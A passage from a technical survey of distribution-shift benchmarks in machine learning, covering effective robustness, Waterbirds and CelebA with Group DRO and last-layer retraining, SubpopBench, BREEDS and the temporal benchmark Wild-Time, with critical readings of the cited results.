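Effective robustness depends on which reference models are used and on how well a line fits them. Taori and colleagues report a nearly perfect fit for ImageNetV2 (r² of 1.00), a good one for ObjectNet (0.95) and a noisier one for a set of frames from YouTube videos (0.83). Where the fit is noisy, an effective robustness of one or two points means little.

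### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that the linear relation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy also holds beyond ImageNet. ID accuracy closely predicted OOD accuracy on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on a synthetic object pose estimation task, and on two WILDS datasets, FMoW and iWildCam. The relation held across architectures, training settings, training set sizes and training durations.

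Why should such different models lie on one line? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, which they present as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each model j has a skill $s_j$ and classifies an image correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaged over the test set, its accuracy is

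$$\alpha_j = \Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

Now write this down for two test sets, 1 and 2, apply the inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ to both, and eliminate the skill:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{j,2}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{j,1}) + v, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

On this scale, all models lie on one line. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, the line's slope u is 1 and every model drops by the same amount.

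The four models in the first table come close to this. Their scores fall by between 0.31 and 0.36 on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, where a sampling error of one point in accuracy corresponds to about 0.03. The same fall on this scale is a smaller drop in percentage points at 83% accuracy than at 56%. The best ImageNet models may therefore drop less because the drop is measured in percentage points, not because they are more robust.

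The model assigns each image one difficulty that is the same for all classifiers. This assumption is wrong if some classifiers rely on a cue that breaks under the shift and others don't, which suggests that the line should fail in those cases. Miller and colleagues found a weaker correlation on several datasets, including on Camelyon17, where stain colour is such a cue, and on some synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10. Their candidate theory, based on Gaussian data, attributes such differences to how a shift changes the covariance of the inputs, meaning how much the inputs vary and how they vary together.

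Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several datasets on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse under the shift. On such datasets, developers who choose models by ID accuracy, as is common, would discard the ones that do best under the shift. Camelyon17 gives only a hint of the same pattern, because results on it vary widely between runs. ERM models chosen for their accuracy at the training hospitals did worse at the new hospital than those chosen on another hospital's slides.

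Some also argue that the line partly results from how researchers build benchmarks. Whatever its cause, the line describes only the datasets and models tested so far, so a developer facing a new kind of shift can't assume it will hold.

### Does robustness to corruptions carry over?

Taori and colleagues ran 204 models under 213 test conditions. They list 78 ordinary models, 86 that used some method for robustness, such as special data augmentation or training on adversarial examples (images with tiny changes chosen to mislead the model), and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains, though these groups add up to only 194. The researchers kept ObjectNet in the comparison despite Borji's objections to its labels, because a substantial drop in accuracy remains after his corrections.

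Many of the robust models withstood synthetic changes better than their standard accuracy predicts, but that advantage mostly disappeared on new photographs. Among models outside the ordinary group, the correlation between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only r = 0.24, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

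More training data helped most consistently, but only a little. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. The largest gain in the best-performing range came from a network trained with the help of 300 million images, which reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network trained on the same number of images gained nothing (−0.2).

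Taori and colleagues tested whether quantity alone matters by training models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet and on as few as 125 of its classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness did not change. The benefit of the large datasets may therefore come from their greater variety. CLIP, a 2021 model trained on images and captions from the web, later achieved much higher effective robustness.

On video, adversarial training was one exception to the average. Taori and colleagues scored each model on its worst frame among neighbouring frames that look alike to people. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. But their relative robustness was negative (−8.5 and −0.7 points for models based on ResNet-50), meaning that ordinary networks were still more accurate on the worst frames, so the gain had no practical value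 there.

The evidence that synthetic training helps is stronger on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment, which trains models on images distorted by other neural networks, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there when combined with a second augmentation method. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points, and its accuracy on ImageNet-R was 5.7 points higher than without adversarial training. These effects are large, perhaps because training on altered images discourages a model from relying on fine texture, which paintings and sculptures do not share with photographs. That would explain why the same methods do so little on ImageNetV2, where the new images are ordinary photographs.

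*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) compares selections of corruptions and finds that some predict robustness to natural changes much better than others. Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to shifts between datasets correlates more strongly with robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur than with robustness to other corruptions. But models trained on brightened or blurred images gained no substantial effective robustness on those shifts.

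Similarly, in WILDS, randomly altering the training images helped a great deal on Camelyon17, where a change of colour resembles a change of stain, but little on iWildCam and FMoW.

Accuracy under corruption also depends on which photographs are corrupted. Borji applied 14 types of corruption to 1,130 ObjectNet images. For every type and strength, three networks were more accurate on objects cropped to their bounding boxes than on the full images. Accuracy was below 20% with impulse noise, frost, snow or zoom blur at medium strength. ImageNet-C uses ImageNet's tidier pictures, so it probably understates how much the same snow or noise would reduce accuracy on photographs of cluttered rooms.

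### From ImageNet to practical tasks

ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet use ImageNet's classes, but many developers take a model pretrained on ImageNet and train it further for a different task. An earlier study by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, which Recht and colleagues summarize, found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy are usually more accurate after this further training too, and that the relation between the two accuracies is roughly linear.

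In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested pretrained models on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in camera-trap photographs or classifying satellite images. Earlier work had mostly used web images gathered to compare models. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83%, but on several of the six datasets, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently bring better results.

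Fang and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found on iWildCam between accuracy at familiar cameras and accuracy at new ones. Miller and colleagues compared models already trained on camera-trap photographs, while Fang and colleagues ask whether a better ImageNet score leads to higher accuracy on tasks like this one. On some tasks it apparently does not, so a developer who wants a classifier for camera traps has little reason to choose the pretrained network with the highest ImageNet score without trying others. The models they tested reach at most 83% on ImageNet, and stronger ones might behave differently. On certain tasks, data augmentation improved results even when a newer architecture did not.

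## Underrepresented groups and misleading cues: Waterbirds, CelebA and SubpopBench

Waterbirds and CelebA test subpopulation shift, as CivilComments does. Each group is a combination of a label and an attribute that the model should ignore, such as the background of a photograph. If the attribute predicts the label in the training data, the model can learn this spurious correlation and fail on the groups where the attribute is misleading.

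### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds to study classifiers that rely on an object's background. They made it as follows:

1. Take bird photographs from CUB, a collection that includes the species and the outline of every bird.
2. Label seabirds (such as gulls, pelicans and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds.
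3. Cut out each bird and paste it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. The water scenes are oceans and lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests.
4. In the training set, give 95% of the birds of each type their usual background and 5% the other one.
5. In the validation and test sets, put half of the birds of each type on each background.

Waterbirds is therefore a synthetic composite, and nobody ever photographed most of its scenes. The training set has 4,795 images:

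| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that ignored the bird and predicted "landbird" for every land background and "waterbird" for every water background would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, an average accuracy of 95.0%. It would misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0%. A classifier that recognized 93% of the birds in each group would have a lower average accuracy.

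On the test set, where the backgrounds are balanced, the background classifier would score 50%. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which brings the classifier's average back to 95%. Papers that use the plain test average report much lower figures for similar models.

### CelebA

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, annotated with many traits. Sagawa and colleagues train a model to predict whether the person is blond, with the person's sex as the misleading cue. These are photographs as collected, and the proportions of the groups are those of the original dataset:

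| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

About 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men. Sex is a much weaker cue for blond hair than the background is for bird type in Waterbirds. A classifier that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 85% for one that always answered "not blond". Sex is misleading only in combination with hair colour. A classifier that judged women's hair perfectly but never called a man blond would have 99.1% average accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy.

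CelebA's official split does not deliberately change group proportions between training and test. The shift is hypothetical, and the worst-group score indicates how the model would do if it were used mainly on blond men.

### Why Group DRO needed strong regularization

Sagawa and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with the usual settings until it fitted the training images almost perfectly. ERM had an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group, raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds but left it at 41.1% on CelebA.

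Large networks can memorize small groups, such as the 1,387 blond men in the CelebA training set. Once they do, the training loss is close to zero in every group, and Group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. The networks still do poorly on new photographs of blond men because they memorized the old ones without learning what the photographs have in common.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, for example by penalizing large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual. Group DRO then reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while ERM fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, because a network trained with ERM that can't fit all the data loses accuracy on the small groups first.

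Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. In the Group DRO model for Waterbirds, the loss was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding a term that depends on the number of training examples $n_g$ in each group g:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left( R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right)$$

Here $R_g$ is the average training loss in group g, and C is a constant chosen on the validation set. The added term is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training has to reduce the loss of the small group further. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

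### Balancing the groups

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) asked whether such methods are necessary. They tested two ways of balancing the groups. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 images (4 × 56) in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. Reweighting keeps all images but samples each group equally often.

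A year later, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a network with ERM and then replaces only its last layer. (Both papers print the Waterbirds group sizes with "land" and "water" exchanged, so that the smallest group appears to be landbirds on water.)

The table gives worst-group accuracies from the three papers. It includes MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The misleading cue there is a negation word such as "never", which is common in contradictions.

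| Paper | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ERM | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| 2019 | Reweighting | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| 2019 | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| 2021 | ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 |
| 2021 | Reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 |
| 2021 | Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| 2021 | Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| 2022 | ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 |
| 2022 | DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |

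Subsampling discards 95% of the Waterbirds images, yet it performed as well as Group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA, to within the variation between runs. It was also about seven times faster per pass through the data. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the images that subsampling discards, and they question whether the benchmarks represent a real problem.

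ERM results vary even more than those of the special methods. Group DRO's lead over ERM on Waterbirds fell from 28 points in 2019 to less than 2 points in 2021, mostly because ERM improved. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, including learning rate and batch size, and chose the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Much of the apparent advantage of special methods may therefore come from comparing them with a poorly tuned baseline.

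MultiNLI is the exception, where Group DRO beats balancing by 8 points. Only about 7% of its training pairs contain one of the negation words, so the model has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling discards more than 95% of the data to remove a weak cue.

Balancing can also fall short for a theoretical reason. Suppose a network could end up as one of three models, with losses of 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 0.6 and 0.6 on two groups. Group DRO selects the third, whose worst loss is 0.6. Any fixed weighting of the groups selects one of the other two, because at least one of them has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less. Sagawa and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the model's parameters, which it isn't for neural networks, and the set of possible models is suitably well behaved.

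### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier combines the network's features into an answer. DFR trains this layer again in three steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the unbalanced training data.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the features.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set in which all groups are equally large.

Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the validation data. Reusing the training data worked less well, perhaps because the network had memorized the rare examples there.

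The method assumes that ERM learns to recognize the bird even when it relies on the background. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions and tested them on the usual images and on birds against plain grey:

| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, usual test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
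|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

All three networks recognized the birds almost equally well when there was no background to mislead them. Some of this ability probably predates the training on Waterbirds, because the networks started from ImageNet weights and ImageNet contains many kinds of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results for networks without pretraining, using artificial images that place an easy picture above a harder one. The exception was the most extreme case, where the easy picture always matched the label and the harder one was a photograph of a car or truck.

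DFR also uses more information than ERM, because it needs group labels for the validation data. On Waterbirds, the validation set is unusually helpful because half of its waterbirds are on land. If waterbirds make up the same share of images as in training, that is about 140 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set.

Useful features can also disappear before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore retrained the classifier on selected features from all layers, and they report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*).

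### SubpopBench and four types of shift

Waterbirds and CelebA both combine a misleading cue with a rare label. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) separated such effects in *Change is Hard* with SubpopBench, which compares 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They trained over 10,000 models.

They treat each input as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which determine the label, and attributes a, such as background or sex. Bayes' theorem then gives

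$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

They assume that the first factor stays the same between training and test. The second changes when an attribute's frequency or its link to the label changes, and the third when the labels' frequencies change. This leads to four types of shift. The last two columns show how many points of worst-group accuracy were gained over ERM by balancing the data while training either the features or the last layer:

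| Shift | What is wrong with the training data | Example | Balanced features | Balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with one label | Cats indoors, dogs outdoors | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rare | X-rays from patients of different race and sex | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | Deaths predicted from clinical notes | −0.2 | +11.9 |
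| Attribute generalization | Some attributes are missing | Objects on unfamiliar backgrounds | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Existing algorithms improved worst-group accuracy consistently under spurious correlations and class imbalance, but little or not at all under the other two types. Retraining the last layer can reduce the weight of a background feature but can't add features the network never learned, which limits the claim that ERM's features are sufficient.

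Without group labels, ERM's worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% over the 12 datasets and DFR's averaged 66.2%, the highest of any method. DFR's lead over ERM comes entirely from Waterbirds, CelebA and two collections of chest X-rays. On six of the other eight datasets, DFR scored slightly below ERM. Its 89.0% on Waterbirds is also partly due to the dataset's design. The validation images already have balanced backgrounds, so retraining on them removes the background cue even without group labels.

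Group DRO scored only 78.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% in 2019, even with group labels and the best model chosen on the test set. Yang and colleagues did not tune the strength of the weight penalty, which may explain the difference, because Group DRO depended heavily on that penalty in the original experiments.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Group labels are expensive to collect, and many methods that train without group labels still need them to choose hyperparameters. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method.

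Yang and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the label that the model predicts worst, is a better substitute for worst-group accuracy than overall accuracy is, and it needs only ordinary labels. They used different criteria to decide when to stop training and compared the results with stopping at the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. Worst-group accuracy was 2.4 points lower on average over the 12 datasets when they used worst-class accuracy, and 10.2 points lower when they used overall accuracy. On the CheXpert chest X-rays, the drops were 0.4 and 30.9 points.

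They measured this effect but did not explain it theoretically, though the group sizes suggest a reason. The worst group often belongs to a rare class, so it has more influence on that class's accuracy than on overall accuracy. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training images but 5.7% of the images of blond people, so a model that misclassifies all of them loses 0.9 points of overall accuracy and 5.7 points of accuracy on the blond class.

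The same calculation shows the method's limit, since a model could still gain more worst-class accuracy by improving on blond women than by recognizing blond men. The loss from using the criterion was 5.0 points on CelebA, among the largest for any dataset, and 0.8 points on Waterbirds, where the balanced backgrounds in the validation set helped. Developers can't count on that help if their validation data have the same skew as their training data.

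### What a higher worst-group accuracy costs

A high worst-group accuracy does not guarantee that people can trust a given answer. Yang and colleagues therefore also report the lowest precision over the classes and the calibration error, which is the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. These are their CelebA results with group labels:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Lowest precision | Calibration error |
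|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.1 | 62.6 | 76.4 | 3.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 89.0 | 61.5 | 8.0 |
| DFR | 91.9 | 90.4 | 63.2 | 8.9 |

Balancing makes a model predict the rare class more often. Suppose 15% of people are blond, and a model correctly labels 95% of them but also labels 10% of the others blond. Its precision is 0.1425 / (0.1425 + 0.085), or about 63%, so more than a third of the people it labels blond are not. In medical diagnosis, similar precision would mean many false alarms.

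The Waterbirds results of Yang and colleagues don't show this trade-off, which they call fundamental. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 91.0% and the lowest precision from 60.7% to 77.5%, and it reduced calibration error from 12.9 to 7.1. The backgrounds in that test set are balanced, so a model that relies on them makes more errors of every kind. The trade-off probably depends on whether the cue still predicts the label for most of the test data, as it does in CelebA.

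### Tiny groups and doubtful labels

Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are imprecise because the smallest groups have few test images. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.3 points for Group DRO's 88.9% on CelebA, which implies that the test set has fewer than 200 blond men. DFR's 88.3% is therefore indistinguishable from Group DRO's score.

Wrong labels also matter most in small groups. If 10 of the 180 men labeled blond in the test set were not blond, a perfect classifier would score only 94% on that group. "Blond" has no sharp boundary, so annotators are likely to disagree on some images. In the Waterbirds training set, one mislabeled image would make up nearly 2% of the smallest group. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have wrong labels and attributes but did not examine the effect.

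Another weakness is that the researchers know the cue in advance and define the groups by it. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on CelebA without using sex to define the groups. They used a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and four irrelevant ones, such as wearing glasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used sex itself and 37.8% for ERM. So approximate groups are much better than none, at least when a good proxy is available. Data with several misleading cues may be harder, because earlier work cited by Yang and colleagues found that reducing a model's reliance on one cue can increase its reliance on another.

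### BREEDS: subclasses missing from training

A model that has learned "dog" from poodles and terriers should also recognize a Dalmatian. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, test this kind of generalization with existing ImageNet photographs:

1. Arrange the ImageNet classes in a hierarchy, so that breeds fall under "dog" and dogs under "mammal".
2. Choose a level of the hierarchy. Its categories, called superclasses, become the labels.
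3. Select the same number of ImageNet classes for each superclass.
4. Randomly assign half of them to training and half to testing.

Santurkar and colleagues took the hierarchy from WordNet, a database of word meanings, but had to revise it by hand. WordNet groups umbrellas with roofs as "coverings", for example, although they look nothing alike. The revised hierarchy yields four tasks:

| Task | Superclasses | ImageNet classes in each | Examples of superclasses |
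|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | Mammal, appliance |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | Fruit, carnivore |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | Ape, bear |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | Fence, ball |

The photographs are real and unaltered, but the researchers create the shift by choosing which subclasses to leave out. They call this a subpopulation shift, but it is closer to domain generalization because the test subclasses never appear in training.

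As a check that the tasks are solvable, crowd workers saw training images from two unnamed superclasses and sorted new images into the two groups. Unfamiliar subclasses lowered the workers' accuracy only slightly, while standard models lost more than 30 points in most cases. These drops are not directly comparable because the workers chose between 2 groups and the models among 13 to 30, but the workers' small drop shows that subclasses within a superclass look alike.

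Models that were more accurate on familiar subclasses also kept a larger share of that accuracy on new ones. Training methods designed to withstand noise and other small changes to images brought small gains but sometimes lowered accuracy on familiar subclasses. Retraining the last layer on labelled images of the new subclasses recovered only part of the lost accuracy. In SubpopBench, which includes Living-17, ERM's accuracy on the worst superclass was 27.7%, and the best of the other algorithms reached 33.1%.

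## Training on earlier years and testing on later ones

In most of the collections described so far, the domains have no order. Any PACS style can be the test domain, and Koh and colleagues assigned the iWildCam cameras to training or test at random. Years are ordered, and the test years all come after the training years, so the model has to extrapolate, whereas a new hospital may resemble a mixture of the old ones. Knowing the order can also help with prediction, because a trend in the training years may continue.

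Leave-one-domain-out would lose both properties. A model that trains on portraits from the 1960s and 1980s has already seen what came after the 1970s.

### Wild-Time

WILDS contains one split of this kind, in its FMoW satellite images. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from such splits. Like WILDS, it requires natural shifts that cause a large drop in performance, but it also requires the shifts to be gradual.

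| Dataset | Input | Label | Examples | Training years | Test years | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Portrait from a US high-school yearbook | Male or female | 37,189 | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | Hairstyles, clothing, smiling |
| FMoW-Time | Satellite image | Land use (62) | 141,696 | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | Buildings, environment |
| MIMIC-IV | Codes for a hospital patient's diagnoses and treatments | Readmitted within 15 days; died in hospital | 270,617 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | Treatments, patient population |
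| HuffPost | News headline | News category (11) | 63,907 | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | Events, style of news |
| arXiv | Title of a research preprint | Subject category (172) | 2,057,952 | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | Research fields |

This version has five datasets and six tasks, because MIMIC-IV has two labels. One passage of the paper still refers to seven datasets. The other two, on drug binding and precipitation, remain in the software package but not in the benchmark.

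The paper is also inconsistent about when the test years for FMoW-Time begin, giving 2016 in the main text and 2013 in the appendix. The sizes of the training and test sets match the yearly counts only if testing starts in 2013, so the table uses that year.

In the preprint titles, the label for the same input can change over time, which is a Y|X-shift. "Neural network attack" was once a phrase from computer security, and later became more common in machine learning. A model that learnt the old association will misclassify newer titles that contain the phrase.

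### One cut-off or a moving one

Yao and colleagues use two protocols. The main one, Eval-Fix, trains the model on the years before a single cut-off year and averages its scores over the later years, weighting each year equally. They also report the score in the worst year. They compute the ID score on a held-out 10% of the examples from each training year (20% for MIMIC-IV).

In Eval-Stream the cut-off moves. The model is updated one period at a time and tested on the next K periods. For the headlines K is 3, which gives this timeline:

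| Latest training year | Test years |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 2013, 2014, 2015 |
| 2013 | 2014, 2015, 2016 |
| 2014 | 2015, 2016, 2017 |
| 2015 | 2016, 2017, 2018 |

Eval-Fix corresponds to the last row. Suppose the first model scores 75, 72 and 70 on its three test years and the second scores 78, 76 and 71. The average over these two rows is 73.7. The worst-time score is the average of the lowest value in each row, or 70.5.

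Eval-Stream is closer to how companies work if they update their models regularly. Eval-Fix is simpler and cheaper, but everything depends on one cut-off.

### The drops, and how the cut-off was chosen

These are the Eval-Fix scores for ERM, in accuracy except for mortality, where the metric is AUC (the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived). The last column shows the score on the later years when the training data came from all years:

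| Task | ID | OOD | Drop | Later years, trained on all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 | 94.6 |
| FMoW-Time | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 | 57.8 |
| MIMIC-IV, readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 | 57.2 |
| MIMIC-IV, mortality | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 | 91.0 |
| HuffPost | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 | 78.1 |
| arXiv | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 | 52.1 |

The average drop is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the ID score. The paper's abstract gives 20%, which may come from the version with seven datasets.

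Even 11.5 points is a larger gap than a typical cut-off would produce. Yao and colleagues tried cut-offs that put between 40% and 80% of the data into training, ran ERM for each one, and kept the cut-off with the largest gap between ID and OOD accuracy. Chance probably inflates that gap further, since the OOD score on Yearbook has a standard deviation of 6.2 points. Choosing the cut-off this way makes sense for comparing training methods, as does the way WILDS selects its datasets, but a school or hospital can't use the result to predict how much accuracy its own model will lose.

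A longer gap between training and test years doesn't always mean a larger drop in performance. On Yearbook, models trained on portraits up to 1970 did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986.

### Drift or a harder later period?

Performance may drop on later data because that data is harder for any model. The last column of the table gives results from a check for this, the mixed-to-test comparison that WILDS uses for wheat. On five of the six tasks, adding later data to the training set recovered between 79% and all of the drop, so the shift seems to account for most of the drop on those tasks.

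Readmission is the exception. Training on all years gave 57.2%, below the 61.3% from training on earlier years only. Yao and colleagues conclude that difficulty does not explain the drops on any task, but their readmission results are evidence against this. Whether a patient returns within 15 days may have become harder to predict from the codes.

The test set contains every example from the later years, and the paper doesn't mention removing those that the second model trained on. If they weren't removed, the scores in the last column are too high.

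Koh and colleagues used a stricter test-to-test comparison on Yelp reviews, one of the datasets they left out of WILDS. A model trained on reviews from 2006 to 2013 reached 76.0% accuracy on reviews from 2014 to 2019. A second model, trained on reviews from those later years, was at most 3.1 points more accurate in any year, so drift over the fourteen years of reviews did little harm to accuracy.

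Another approach is to fix the test year and vary the training year. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a model on each year of Hong Kong hospital data from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The AUC was 0.852 with data from 2008, 0.881 with data from 2013 and 0.878 with data from 2017. Using data nine years older lowered the AUC by only 0.026, and the newest data did not give the highest AUC.

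For language models, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, subtract the difficulty of each month directly. If $E_{i,j}$ is the error on month j of a model trained up to month i, and $E^*_j$ is the error of a reference model trained on all months, the regret is

$$R_{i,j} = E_{i,j} - E^*_j$$

If a month is hard for every model, both terms rise and the regret stays the same. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) proposes other metrics for the same purpose and tests them on Yearbook and FMoW-Time.

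### What else changes with the calendar

Even a drop that later training data would remove need not come from a gradual change in the world.

A model cannot predict a category that did not exist during training. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem for the headlines by keeping only the 11 of 41 categories that appear in every year, but they describe no such filter for the preprints. The preprint server added sections for economics and electrical engineering in 2017, after the training cut-off, so some of the 172 preprint categories may be missing from the training years.

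The hospital tasks use ICD-9, a system of diagnosis codes that American hospitals replaced with ICD-10 in October 2015, during the test years. Yao and colleagues don't explain how they handled records in the new system. Part of the 18-point drop for mortality prediction may therefore come from the change in codes rather than changes in medicine. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) treats such coding changes and the pandemic as separate causes of declining performance in models that predict suicide risk from 2005 to 2021 records.

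The precipitation data cover a single year. Yao and colleagues trained on October to April and tested on May to August, so the split compares seasons and can't show a longer trend. They dropped the dataset because adding the later months to training barely helped (47.6% against 46.1%).

The year assigned to a preprint is the year its record was updated, so a paper written in 2010 and revised in 2018 would count as a test example from 2018. This probably makes the shift look milder than it is.

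### Training methods against ERM

Yao and colleagues compared ERM with twelve other methods, including continual-learning methods, which train on one period after another. The simplest of these, fine-tuning, continues training on the newest data. EWC and SI also limit how much the weights that mattered for earlier years can change, and A-GEM keeps some old examples.

The invariance methods, which include CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, need training data divided into domains. Yao and colleagues slide a window over the years and treat the years in each window as one domain, so seven years and a window of three give five overlapping domains. Mixup and LISA train on blends of examples. The self-supervised methods, SimCLR and SwAV, first learn from the images without labels. SWA averages the model's weights over the course of training.

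These are the OOD scores, with the best method of each family:

| Task | ERM | Continual learning | Invariance | Self-supervised | SWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 79.5 | 82.0 | 83.7 | 78.6 | 84.3 |
| FMoW-Time | 54.1 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 44.9 | 54.1 |
| Readmission | 61.3 | 66.4 | 58.8 | – | 59.1 |
| Mortality | 72.9 | 63.4 | 78.0 | – | 69.5 |
| HuffPost | 70.4 | 70.5 | 71.2 | – | 71.0 |
| arXiv | 45.9 | 50.4 | 47.8 | – | 44.4 |

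No family of methods beats ERM on every task, even though picking each family's best member by its test score inflates the families' results. Invariance leads ERM by 5 points on mortality, but this is well within the noise, since ERM's standard deviation there is 9.0 points over three runs.

The clearest gain is on preprint titles, where fine-tuning scored 51.4% on the training years and 50.3% on later ones, a drop of about one point compared with eight for ERM. Fine-tuning ends with the newest training data, which are the most similar to the test data. On satellite images, the continual-learning methods scored about ten points below ERM on both the training years and later ones, so they had learnt the task less well to begin with.

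Yao and colleagues note that most continual-learning methods are designed to keep a model from forgetting past data, whereas Wild-Time tests models only on future data. Their results under Eval-Stream mostly agree with those under Eval-Fix.

### Decay without retraining

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, tested models on yearbook portraits, Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023 and preprints from 2000 to 2025. At each cut-off, they trained the model on all data up to that point and scored it on every test period. This gives each model a matrix of scores with a row for each cut-off and a column for each test period. Decay is the average score on the latest training period minus the average on all later periods.

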